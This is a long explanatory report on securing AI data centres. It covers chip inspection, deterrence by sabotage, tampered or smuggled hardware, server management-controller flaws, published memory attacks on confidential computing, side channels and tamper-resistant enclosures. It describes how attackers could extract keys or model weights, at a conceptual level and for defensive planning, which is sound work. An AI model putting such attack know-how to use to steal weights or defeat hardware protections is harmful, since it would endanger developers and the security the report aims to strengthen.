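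Images can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it could use, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and then visit the declared data centres to check that none are missing. The pair also want governments to monitor data-centre construction, because each method can catch what the other misses.

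Inspections conflict with physical security much more than a map does. An inspector who counts chips walks through the halls, sees the doors and cameras, and reports to an organisation that includes the company's most dangerous opponents. Many sites are also too sensitive to open to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule covering every data centre above 5 megawatts would include some that run governments' classified networks, while most of the others would contain no AI chips. They suggest security cameras as a less intrusive measure for some purposes. Before the first visit, governments would have to agree on what inspectors may see. Companies could help by designing new sites so that inspectors can count the chips without touring the whole building.

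### Vulnerability as a deterrent

Some strategists have argued that it may be useful for data centres to stay vulnerable. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a government can sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears the rival will build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. It would start with hacking and attack the rival's data centres only as a last resort. Each side knows that the other can do this, so neither has much to gain from a race for dominance.

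The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM depends on the same features that worry security planners. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes frontier sites as something an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade". In the model above, the threat works only while a state expects to gain from an attack, as it does with the ordinary site, so hardening that makes the attack pointless also removes the threat. A government might bury its largest training cluster only to protect it from terrorists, but its rival could take the digging as preparation for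 a race and strike before the tunnel was finished.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or reliable enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), the forecaster and AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everyone would recognise. Progress is gradual, and governments may disagree about which step goes too far. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that rivals can't observe progress well enough. Chips and buildings are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm could produce a sudden advance on modest hardware. A government that relied on evidence like Epoch's might bomb a harmless site or miss the dangerous one.

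A vague threat can still deter, since a government that doesn't know exactly what would provoke a strike may avoid anything that might. But vagueness also makes a mistaken strike more likely, and a state whose data centre is bombed might retaliate against something other than a data centre. Such retaliation seems the more serious problem, because MAIM has to work between states with nuclear weapons.

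The wars of 2026 showed that governments will attack data centres. They are a poor test of MAIM, because Iran and Ukraine were already at war and neither was trying to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Iran's threat against the Stargate campus is a closer match. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the general who released the video said that Iran would strike if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. As in MAIM, he threatened an expensive, visible and poorly protected data centre to deter a rival, but his aim was to protect power stations and water supplies.

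A company can improve its fences, guards and door checks without deciding whether MAIM is right. These measures can stop a lone attacker but not a missile, so they don't weaken a rival state's threat. Only measures that could defeat an army conflict with MAIM, and a government would probably have to pay for most of those.

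## Chips and equipment tampered with, stolen or diverted before installation

Fences, guards and door checks protect a server only after it arrives. Until then, its security depends on the many companies that make, store and ship it. A war could also stop the factories from making more servers.

### One server, from design to disposal

| Step | What could go wrong | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
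| Chip design | Someone adds a hidden function or copies the plans | The designer's own engineers |
| Fabrication and packaging | Alteration, faulty chips, a halt in supply | The factory and the designer, by testing finished chips |
| Server assembly | A substituted or added part | The assembler, by comparing boards with a reference |
| Shipping and storage | Theft, diversion, tampering in a warehouse | Freight companies, customs officers and the buyer |
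| Installation | Tampering by a technician or another tenant | The data centre's operator |
| Repair | An altered or counterfeit spare part | The operator |
| Disposal | Sale of chips to a forbidden buyer, or of disks with data on them | The operator and its auditors |

Alterations at the first two steps would be the hardest to find. One of Nvidia's Blackwell processors has 208 billion transistors, too many to inspect individually, and a hidden function could stay idle during every factory test. Adding one would also be very hard, because the attacker would need the design files, rare expertise and probably somebody inside a well-guarded factory.

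Accidental chip faults are much more common than deliberate ones. According to NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, many defective chips pass their factory tests and later produce wrong results. A saboteur who wanted to spoil a training run could make the damage look like one of these faults.

Inspectors can see more at the assembly stage. The American server maker Supermicro says on its customer web page, *Security Center*, that it checks its motherboards by visual inspection and X-ray. An X-ray can reveal an extra part but not a change to the software stored in a legitimate one.

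Once installed, a server may be in a building that the buyer shares with other tenants. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that American and Chinese companies sometimes lease space in the same data centre, and argue that an attacker there could "simply walk in" and alter hardware. This would be harder at a site with locked racks and a camera on each one, but cheaper shared sites may have neither.

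Inspecting the original delivery isn't enough, because operators keep replacing failed parts. A spare power supply that arrives three years later should get the same checks as the first one, though a technician under pressure to get a customer's server running again may be tempted to skip them.

### The controller that works while the server is off

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that reports temperature, power use and fan speed, and lets a technician restart or repair the server remotely. It has its own processor and software and keeps running when the server is off.

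A BMC needs broad privileges to do this job. According to NIST, it can change a server's start-up settings, control how the machine starts and install new firmware, the built-in software that runs a device before the operating system loads. An intruder who controls the BMC can keep access even after the owner reinstalls the operating system and replaces the disks.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers and at least as many baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Administrators manage the BMCs together over a separate network, so whoever controls that network may control every machine. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this among the gaps in existing security standards, because a single compromise can spread across the cluster.

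Nvidia's security researchers found 18 flaws in baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware that many server makers use, and built nine working attacks, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The supplier, American Megatrends, fixed the flaws. The researchers recommend keeping BMCs on an isolated network, installing updates quickly and asking suppliers how they build and test the firmware. The US government has added a BMC flaw to its list of weaknesses that attackers have used, according to Cybersecurity News.

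One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the world's BMC chips, according to Harris and Harris. Buyers order thousands of identical servers, so at any one site, probably either nearly all the servers use ASPEED chips or almost none do. The brothers expect that China is already targeting ASPEED, which is reasonable given the company's position, but they cite no evidence that anyone has compromised its chips. The flaws Nvidia found were in another company's firmware, so replacing ASPEED's chips would not have removed them.

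Harris and Harris want an American alternative to existing baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the chips used to manage servers remotely, that is simple enough for outsiders to check thoroughly. They also want the government to guarantee orders to attract a manufacturer. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems put the BMC on a separate module, which should make it easier to replace.

### Power and cooling equipment from China

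The chips come from a friendly country, but some of the power equipment comes from China. Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as a back door for sabotage. They also list generators, backup power units and copper cables among the Chinese-made equipment that data centres need. The small industrial computers that control the pumps, valves and switches come from a wider range of sources, but an attacker who controls them could stop the cooling without touching a server.

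China could also keep the equipment for itself. The brothers predict that deliveries will lengthen "mysteriously" as Chinese factories serve their own country's data centres first. Buyers have already been waiting years for transformers, and the brothers admit that deliberate delays would look the same as those caused by ordinary high demand, so the prediction is almost impossible to test.

The US government has begun to act on inverters, which turn direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet. According to Fox Business' *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*, officials fear that foreign companies could switch them off remotely or use them to collect data. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added connected inverters made in any foreign country to its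 list of unacceptable security risks, as the FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. New models of these inverters can't get the FCC approval they need.

Three weeks later the commission narrowed the rule to inverters that work alongside the public grid and can connect to a network, and exempted those that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit (FCC, 2026). The Pentagon had advised that other inverters pose only local risks, which their owners can generally manage. That makes sense for the grid, but a problem at one site can still stop a whole data centre. Like the substation rule that followed the Metcalf shooting, this rule protects the grid and leaves data centre owners to manage the remaining risks.

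### Proven tampering and suspected tampering

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had gotten factories to add a spy chip about the size of a grain of rice to server boards made for Supermicro. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources and said the operation reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. That December, Supermicro said an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

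In the eight years since Bloomberg's story, nobody has publicly produced an altered board. It is unlikely that a government seized and classified the evidence, because the companies issued specific denials and can be sued for misleading their investors. The attack Bloomberg described is physically possible, but a security team shouldn't treat the story as an example of it.

The evidence for other cases is much stronger. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal document in which America's National Security Agency described intercepting servers and routers in transit, adding surveillance devices and sending them on to the buyers. In September 2024 thousands of pagers and radios exploded in Lebanon, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. Israel had hidden explosives in them and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Both operations show that a capable state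 can alter ordinary electronics without the buyer noticing, though neither involved AI.

Criminals mostly substitute equipment to make money. In 2024 an American court sentenced a Florida businessman to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment from China, some of which ended up in US military systems. Counterfeit equipment can cause harm by failing, even if it isn't built to spy. In 2021 an Iranian security company described malicious software that had hidden in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and wiped the servers' disks. That attack is well documented, but nothing suggests that anyone installed the software before delivery.

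The evidence about Chinese power equipment is weaker. Harris and Harris state as fact that Chinese-made transformers have contained back-door electronics, citing a report by the broadcaster CBN. The best-known suspected case is a transformer meant for a substation in Colorado, which federal officials sent to Sandia National Laboratories for inspection in 2019. The government has never published the findings. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries, but its sources were anonymous and didn't name the manufacturers. An undocumented radio could be a back door or a cheap part the manufacturer didn't list, but it is worth disconnecting in either case.

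None of the proven cases is an attack on an AI data centre. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful tampering is hard to notice and companies have little reason to announce it.

### The case for a standard and a map

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The two researchers single out three neglected methods of attack: tampering in the supply chain, smuggling model weights out of a building, and side channels, in which attackers learn secrets from a machine's power use or emissions. They think the most urgent problems are those that affect only AI hardware, take state-level skills to exploit, or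 involve several suppliers, none of which feels responsible.

IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments:

1. Write a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current good practice and adding levels that could resist a state.
2. Pay for research into neglected defences, including chips that leak less information and safer hardware supply chains.
3. Have companies and governments share information about attacks and near misses. The paper gives the example of OpenAI, which didn't tell the authorities about a breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government.
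4. Find out which important components come from China, then move their production to more trusted places.

The first has made some progress. NIST's July draft is meant to lead to security guidelines, which would be voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (Wiley Rein, 2026) points out that the draft leaves the supply chain, power and cooling systems, buildings and staff to a related project. Those are most of the subjects a physical security team would look up. A NIST workshop programme (2026) does include sessions on facilities and supply chains, and a talk on a framework for an AI data centre standard.

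The fourth recommendation combines an inexpensive task, mapping the Chinese components, with a very expensive one, moving the factories. A government could complete the map within months by requiring operators to ask their suppliers, and the suppliers to ask theirs. Moving the factories would take far longer, but the map would show which ones to move first. The map would also help an enemy choose targets, so the government should keep the detailed version confidential.

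### How well the defences work

Inspection on arrival catches careless or widespread tampering. Suppose somebody has altered ten servers in a delivery of 12,500, and the buyer takes 500 apart at random. Even if every examination is perfect, the chance of finding at least one altered server is only

1 − (1 − 500/12,500)¹⁰ ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three. If the attacker had altered 1,000 servers, the buyer would almost certainly find one. Harris and Harris consider screening useful but inadequate against an attacker like China, which controls large parts of the supply chain. Inspectors also need a trustworthy sample for comparison. If the factory altered every board, the altered board would look normal.

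With signed firmware, the manufacturer attaches a digital signature to each version, and the device won't run firmware without a valid one. The check has to start from a component that nobody can rewrite, which engineers call a hardware root of trust. The check stops a warehouse worker from loading modified firmware onto a server that enforces it, but not someone who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key. It also can't correct mistakes in firmware that the manufacturer has approved.

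Whether a company should buy from several suppliers depends on what it fears. Suppose each of two BMC suppliers independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. A company that uses only one supplier has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of all its servers. If it splits the order equally between the two, the chance of losing every server falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to almost 2 per cent. Splitting the order therefore suits a company that mainly wants to keep answering customers' questions, but not one that mainly wants to protect its weights, because a thief may need only one way in.

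Trusted factories reduce the risk by vetting staff and controlling access to the products, but a buyer may trust the wrong factory. For decades governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and weakened its machines. Producing the machines domestically would have protected those governments from this particular deception.

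A former intelligence official, applying the standard for weapons of mass destruction, told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is full control of the supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing every component. The brothers expect that moving the critical supply chains to America or its allies would take years, and experience with chip factories supports them. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant, at a cost of $12 billion, in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. By March 2025 its planned American investment had grown to $165 billion. That pays for only part of the chain, and the factories still need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

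Even full control of the supply chain wouldn't guarantee security. A country that owned every mine and factory would employ hundreds of thousands of people in them, and some could be bribed or threatened. Full control mostly turns a supply-chain problem into an insider problem. That helps a lot, because a government can vet its own workers and prosecute them, but it would still need to carry out inspections.

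A company that can't wait for new factories can limit what a bad component can do, even without knowing which component is bad. Isolating the network makes it hard for a compromised BMC to send data to the attacker, and a strict limit on outgoing data makes stealing weights slow even if the BMC gets around the isolation. These measures do less against a component designed only to fail on a certain date. To prepare for that, the company needs spares from another source.

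### Sound chips in the wrong hands

A stolen or smuggled Nvidia chip usually works as designed. Theft is a simpler problem than smuggling. In October 2021, thieves in California took a shipment of graphics cards from a lorry. The cards retailed for about $300 to $2,000 each. AI servers cost far more, so sealed lorries, vetted drivers and insurance are easy to justify.

Unlike theft or tampering, smuggling leaves the manufacturer paid and the buyer satisfied. It harms the governments that banned the sale and the AI developers whose Chinese competitors gain computing power. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

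A bigger case followed on 8 December 2026, when the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that he helped divert Supermicro servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, puts the alleged scheme in the billions of dollars. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who had ordered the servers, and one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Two other men already faced charges in the case, and one is awaiting trial.

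Prosecutors say the smugglers showed American inspectors fake servers after the real ones had gone to China. If that is true, counting boxes is a poor form of inspection. An inspector would have to switch the machines on and verify each chip's identity.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers, in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. A tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse and provide evidence for a trial, but smugglers who know about the practice can search shipments for trackers. Trackers also work only for shipments that officials already suspect.

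### Asking a chip where it is

A location check would use the chip itself. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside, and times the reply. The speed of light in glass fibre then sets a limit:

greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds.

A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response, but they can't make it look closer because they can't make light travel faster. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method's developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips.

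The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in China. Busy networks can also make a chip that is in the right place look too far away. The most secure data centres keep their machines offline, so their chips can't respond at all, and inspectors would need to visit those sites instead.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory in the United States. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, it would also require chip makers to report possible diversions and the Commerce Department to study further methods. The House Rules Committee's 2025 version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, would have accepted timed replies, periodic visits or, under certain conditions, a certificate from an American company that controlled the chips. The alleged replicas are a reason to prefer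 timed replies, or visits that include an electronic test.

Congress seems close to passing the act. The text of the annual House defence bill included it on 8 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress could pass the controls within days. The package would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Building, storing and displaying fake servers takes many people, and a reward might persuade one of them to talk.

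Nvidia has moved towards location checks before any law requires them. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A year later it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products, so that the Commerce Department can audit them (Prokerala, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The rule doesn't cover every buyer, and Nvidia would be checking its own customers.

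The industry's main objection was that the checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review). Foster is not neutral and has no written evidence, but Nvidia's new rule for cloud companies makes his account easier to believe.

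A better objection is that the checks could weaken security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government back door that the Clinton administration promoted until a researcher found a serious flaw in 1994. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. That answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's machines, but not the fear of badly written software on millions of chips. A list of where all those chips are would also be valuable to anyone planning an attack, so the government would have to guard it much better than a commercial database.

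### Dependence on Taiwan

Inspections, trackers and location checks cannot secure the supply of new chips. A 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. That share has probably fallen as TSMC's American production has grown, but in 2025 Harris and Harris still described both fabrication and packaging as largely Taiwanese. China claims Taiwan and regularly holds military exercises around it. A blockade could stop chip exports even if the factories were undamaged.

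Earthquakes are a smaller danger to TSMC than an invasion, because it can design its buildings and machines to withstand an earthquake but not an invasion. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, the company had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours.

AI services wouldn't stop immediately if a war cut off the supply of new chips. A developer that lost 5 per cent of its chips each year to breakdowns and couldn't replace them would still have about 90 per cent after two years. But if it had planned to double its computing power every year, it would by then have less than a quarter of what it expected. Competitors would mostly be in the same position, unless they had a supplier elsewhere.

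American factories reduce the risk only if the later steps move too. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan then for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. A developer could also stockpile finished chips, but this would be expensive because Nvidia releases better ones about once a year, and a company short of computing power will usually want to use its spares.

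## Experiments in which researchers could touch the hardware

A dishonest technician with a badge can get past the fence and the door checks and open a server that arrived at the data centre unaltered. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and let a remote party check what is running, might still protect the model weights. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three experiments, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they defeated these features on Intel and AMD servers. None of the equipment cost much more than $1,000.

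### How confidential computing works

Companies have long encrypted files on disks and data crossing a network. But an ordinary program can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt them first, and whoever controls the server can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing deals with this in four steps:

1. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which the operating system and its administrators can't read.
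2. It encrypts everything that the protected program writes to memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. It records which program it has loaded and signs a report about this, called an attestation, with a second key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. A distant user checks the report and, if it is in order, sends the data or the key that unlocks it.

An AI developer can use the last step to protect its weights by sending them to the server encrypted and releasing the key only if the report shows a genuine processor running the approved software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the company running the chip from the company securing it and from the customer who owns the data. A developer that rents its servers would no longer have to trust the server owner's administrators.

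The big developers want confidential computing. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security, and it came fourth in importance. OpenAI has called for extending the technique to AI chips, Anthropic has published a joint white paper on using it to run models, and Google DeepMind's safety framework includes it for the highest-risk models. Most of the work so far covers inference rather than training, although training handles equally sensitive material, including unfinished models.

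### Three attacks on memory

In each experiment the researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the server's memory and the rest of the machine.

| Experiment | Processors | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel (third-generation Xeon) and AMD | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel (third-generation Xeon) | About $1,000 | The key that signs Intel's reports |
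| TEE.fail | Intel (fifth-generation Xeon) and AMD (Zen 5) | Under $1,000 | The key that signs Intel's reports, and signing keys from a protected program on AMD |

WireTap (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory. Some of the WireTap team then extended their method to current machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the extended attack as affecting nearly all server products of this kind on sale. The Intel machine the researchers attacked was fully up to date, and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted.

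The researchers got at protected data without breaking the cipher. On these server processors, the same data at the same place in memory always looks the same once encrypted, so an observer who can't read a value can still see when it comes back and may be able to guess what it is. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited such repetitions. The Battering RAM board instead interfered with the signals between processor and memory, which let the researchers reach data that should have been out of bounds.

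An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption every time it wrote to memory, which protected it from this kind of attack, but it could cover only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that protection so that the server version could cover up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. That was a reasonable choice for servers in guarded buildings, but it means the design relies on the guards to keep attackers away from the hardware.

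The most quoted result is the low price of the equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues brought it below $1,000 by using second-hand parts and simple tools. That moves the equipment from the budget of a criminal gang (OC3 on RAND's scale) to that of an amateur (OC1). The whole attack still takes more than an amateur, because someone has to reach the server and open it. For TEE.fail, the attacker also needs control of the operating system and a measuring instrument connected to the machine, and the instrument would be easy to spot in a hall with a camera on every rack.

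Battering RAM is more worrying in this respect because its board is small. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. It gives maintenance staff as an example of people who could have that access.

### What this meant for Nvidia's protected mode

Nvidia sells its own version of confidential computing for AI chips. An early release depended on a protected environment run by the server's ordinary Intel or AMD processor, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Part II* of a report on hardware that could prove how a company uses its AI chips.

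Chuang and colleagues made unprotected software pass Nvidia's check without breaking into the Nvidia chip. They used the stolen Intel key to forge the ordinary processor's report, and they presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from theirs.

A thief may therefore not need to enter the developer's data centre. He can buy a server, extract its key at home, and wait for somebody to send valuable data to what looks like a protected machine. Networks that accept computers from strangers, such as the blockchain services the researchers used as test cases, are the most exposed. A frontier developer that rents from Microsoft or Amazon knows which company should have its machines. If it can verify that the company has a given machine, it can refuse to send weights anywhere else.

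### The manufacturers' replies

Intel (2025) responded to the first two experiments by citing its 2021 paper, which had already said that its protection did not cover such attacks. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public register of security flaws. Intel added that an optional mode on its newer server processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and that users should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel's notice on *TEE.fail* (2025) that October did not change this position.

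AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues. SecurityWeek reported that neither company appeared concerned about Battering RAM. Months earlier, Petrie and Aarne had noted that Nvidia didn't claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering either.

The manufacturers disclosed the limit, so it is unfair to say they broke a promise. But KU Leuven says these features are meant to shield data even from the cloud provider, which employs the people who open the servers. A customer who has read only the sales material could easily expect more protection than the manufacturers offer.

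A software update won't repair the weakness. Intel and AMD had issued fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment. Van Bulck, one of the Battering RAM researchers, said in a May 2026 talk that Battering RAM defeats those fixes too. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust fix in new hardware.

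### Proving who holds the machine

Since the encryption can't be repaired soon, much recent research is about how to check whether a server is in a guarded building. The owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number, and a distant user checks that it matches the number in the processor's report. If a thief forges a report with a key from his own server, the report is tied to the wrong number and the user rejects it.

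AMD offers a version of this to cloud companies registered with it. Intel's version is open to any owner but covers only Intel's processors. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with AMD and Intel processors and with Arm's design, though the Arm test used emulated hardware because no real machines were available. The check took about five milliseconds. An owner that sells a server or suspects tampering can cancel the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

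This works well against a thief who has a server at home, but it doesn't protect against a technician in the data hall. Sakurai leaves that threat to the owner. A certificate from Amazon would prove that Amazon manages the server, but not that Amazon's staff watched the last person to open it.

### Listening to the hardware

Side channels such as power use, radio emission, sound and timing can reveal secrets, so an attacker may not need to connect anything to the memory. For example, a chip draws slightly more current for some operations than for others, so someone who measures the current many times may be able to work out a secret number such as an encryption key.

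Designers of secure processors often don't try to defend against attackers with physical access. *BliMe* (2022), a design for computing safely on other people's data, is one example, although the paper acknowledges that such attackers can use stronger side channels based on power, electromagnetic emissions and temperature.

IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers can't easily check, because the manufacturers keep their designs secret. One reason to expect weaknesses is that AI chips were built for speed and for use in locked buildings. Makers of bank cards, by contrast, have worked on defenses against side channels for decades, because a thief can hold the card in his hand. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University worked out the structure of neural networks from the emissions of a small Google AI chip. The result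 may not hold for a large GPU surrounded by thousands of others, which is a much noisier target.

A slow side channel threatens keys far more than weights. If the channel leaked 1,000 bits a second, an attacker could extract a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, but two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. The attacker could use the key to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights, so developers should change keys often and limit what each one unlocks.

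Distance helps because a radio signal weakens as it spreads. In open space its power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the power. That listener needs about a hundred times as many measurements to average out the noise, so an hour's work takes about four days. A data centre with a wide strip of land inside its fence already has this protection, unlike an office in the middle of a city.

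Shielding, usually a metal enclosure, blocks much of the signal at the source. A shield that lets through a millionth of the power weakens the signal as much as moving the listener from one metre away to one kilometre. But the shield needs openings for doors, air and cables, and each one can leak. Signals can also travel along the power cable unless the operator fits filters. Neither shielding nor distance helps against an insider standing next to the rack, or against someone who times the server's responses over the network.

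### Seals and cameras

A seal only shows afterwards that someone has opened the case, and a camera may show who. Petrie and Aarne suggest using both, as in the monitoring of nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. They concede that people have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

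That is a good argument for checking a treaty and a weaker one for protecting weights. Suppose each server an intruder opens carries a 1 per cent chance of discovery. A government that wants to cheat on a limit on AI training might have to alter 500 servers, and the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A thief might need to open only five, which gives a chance of about 5 per cent that a broken seal will reveal the theft. Even then, the weights may already have left the building.

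Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years. The project would start by studying how data centres handle security and repairs today, then test seals, locks and cameras under realistic conditions, and ideally have an outside team try to defeat the result. They want something usable within one to three years. If a person-year costs $300,000, the work would cost between $600,000 and $3 million, about the price of one to six AI servers. They don't explain how they reached the estimate, which leaves out the cost of fitting the seals to every machine. Even if the estimate is several times too low, a single large developer could pay for the research and share the results.

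### Enclosures that erase their keys

To protect weights, an enclosure has to react before the intruder reaches the chip. The usual design has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and a circuit inside erases the encryption keys, which makes the encrypted data useless to the intruder. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Another design derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so damage to the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but it may react too slowly to some attacks unless it also has sensors.

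Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosures that permanently disable the chip. A government might want these for a treaty, to stop a rival from breaking the seal and continuing to use the chip. For protecting weights, they seem excessive because of false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 125 a year. If the enclosures only erase keys, staff can check each affected server and reload them, but if they destroy the hardware, at half a million dollars per server, the operator loses more than $60 million a year.

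Key-erasing enclosures already exist for small devices that store banks' and governments' encryption keys. In April 2025, four products on sale held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

AI chips are much harder to enclose because of their heat. One of Nvidia's B200 chips gives off up to 1,200 watts, as much as a small electric heater. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure. Liquid cooling needs either pipes that pass through the enclosure or a sealed loop that transfers its heat to a second loop outside.

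Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations on them inside one tamper-resistant box. Its interface would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for copying the weights. Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. The module would have no operating system and far fewer parts to check.

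The experts ranked the module eighth in importance, but nobody can buy one yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. It also wouldn't stop distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the protected model's answers.

### Why repairs make sealing hard

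An enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it, but AI hardware breaks down. Suppose each GPU has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Even ignoring failures in the fans, cables and power supplies, the chance that a sealed box of eight needs opening within the year is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. For a sealed rack of 72, it is more than 97 per cent.

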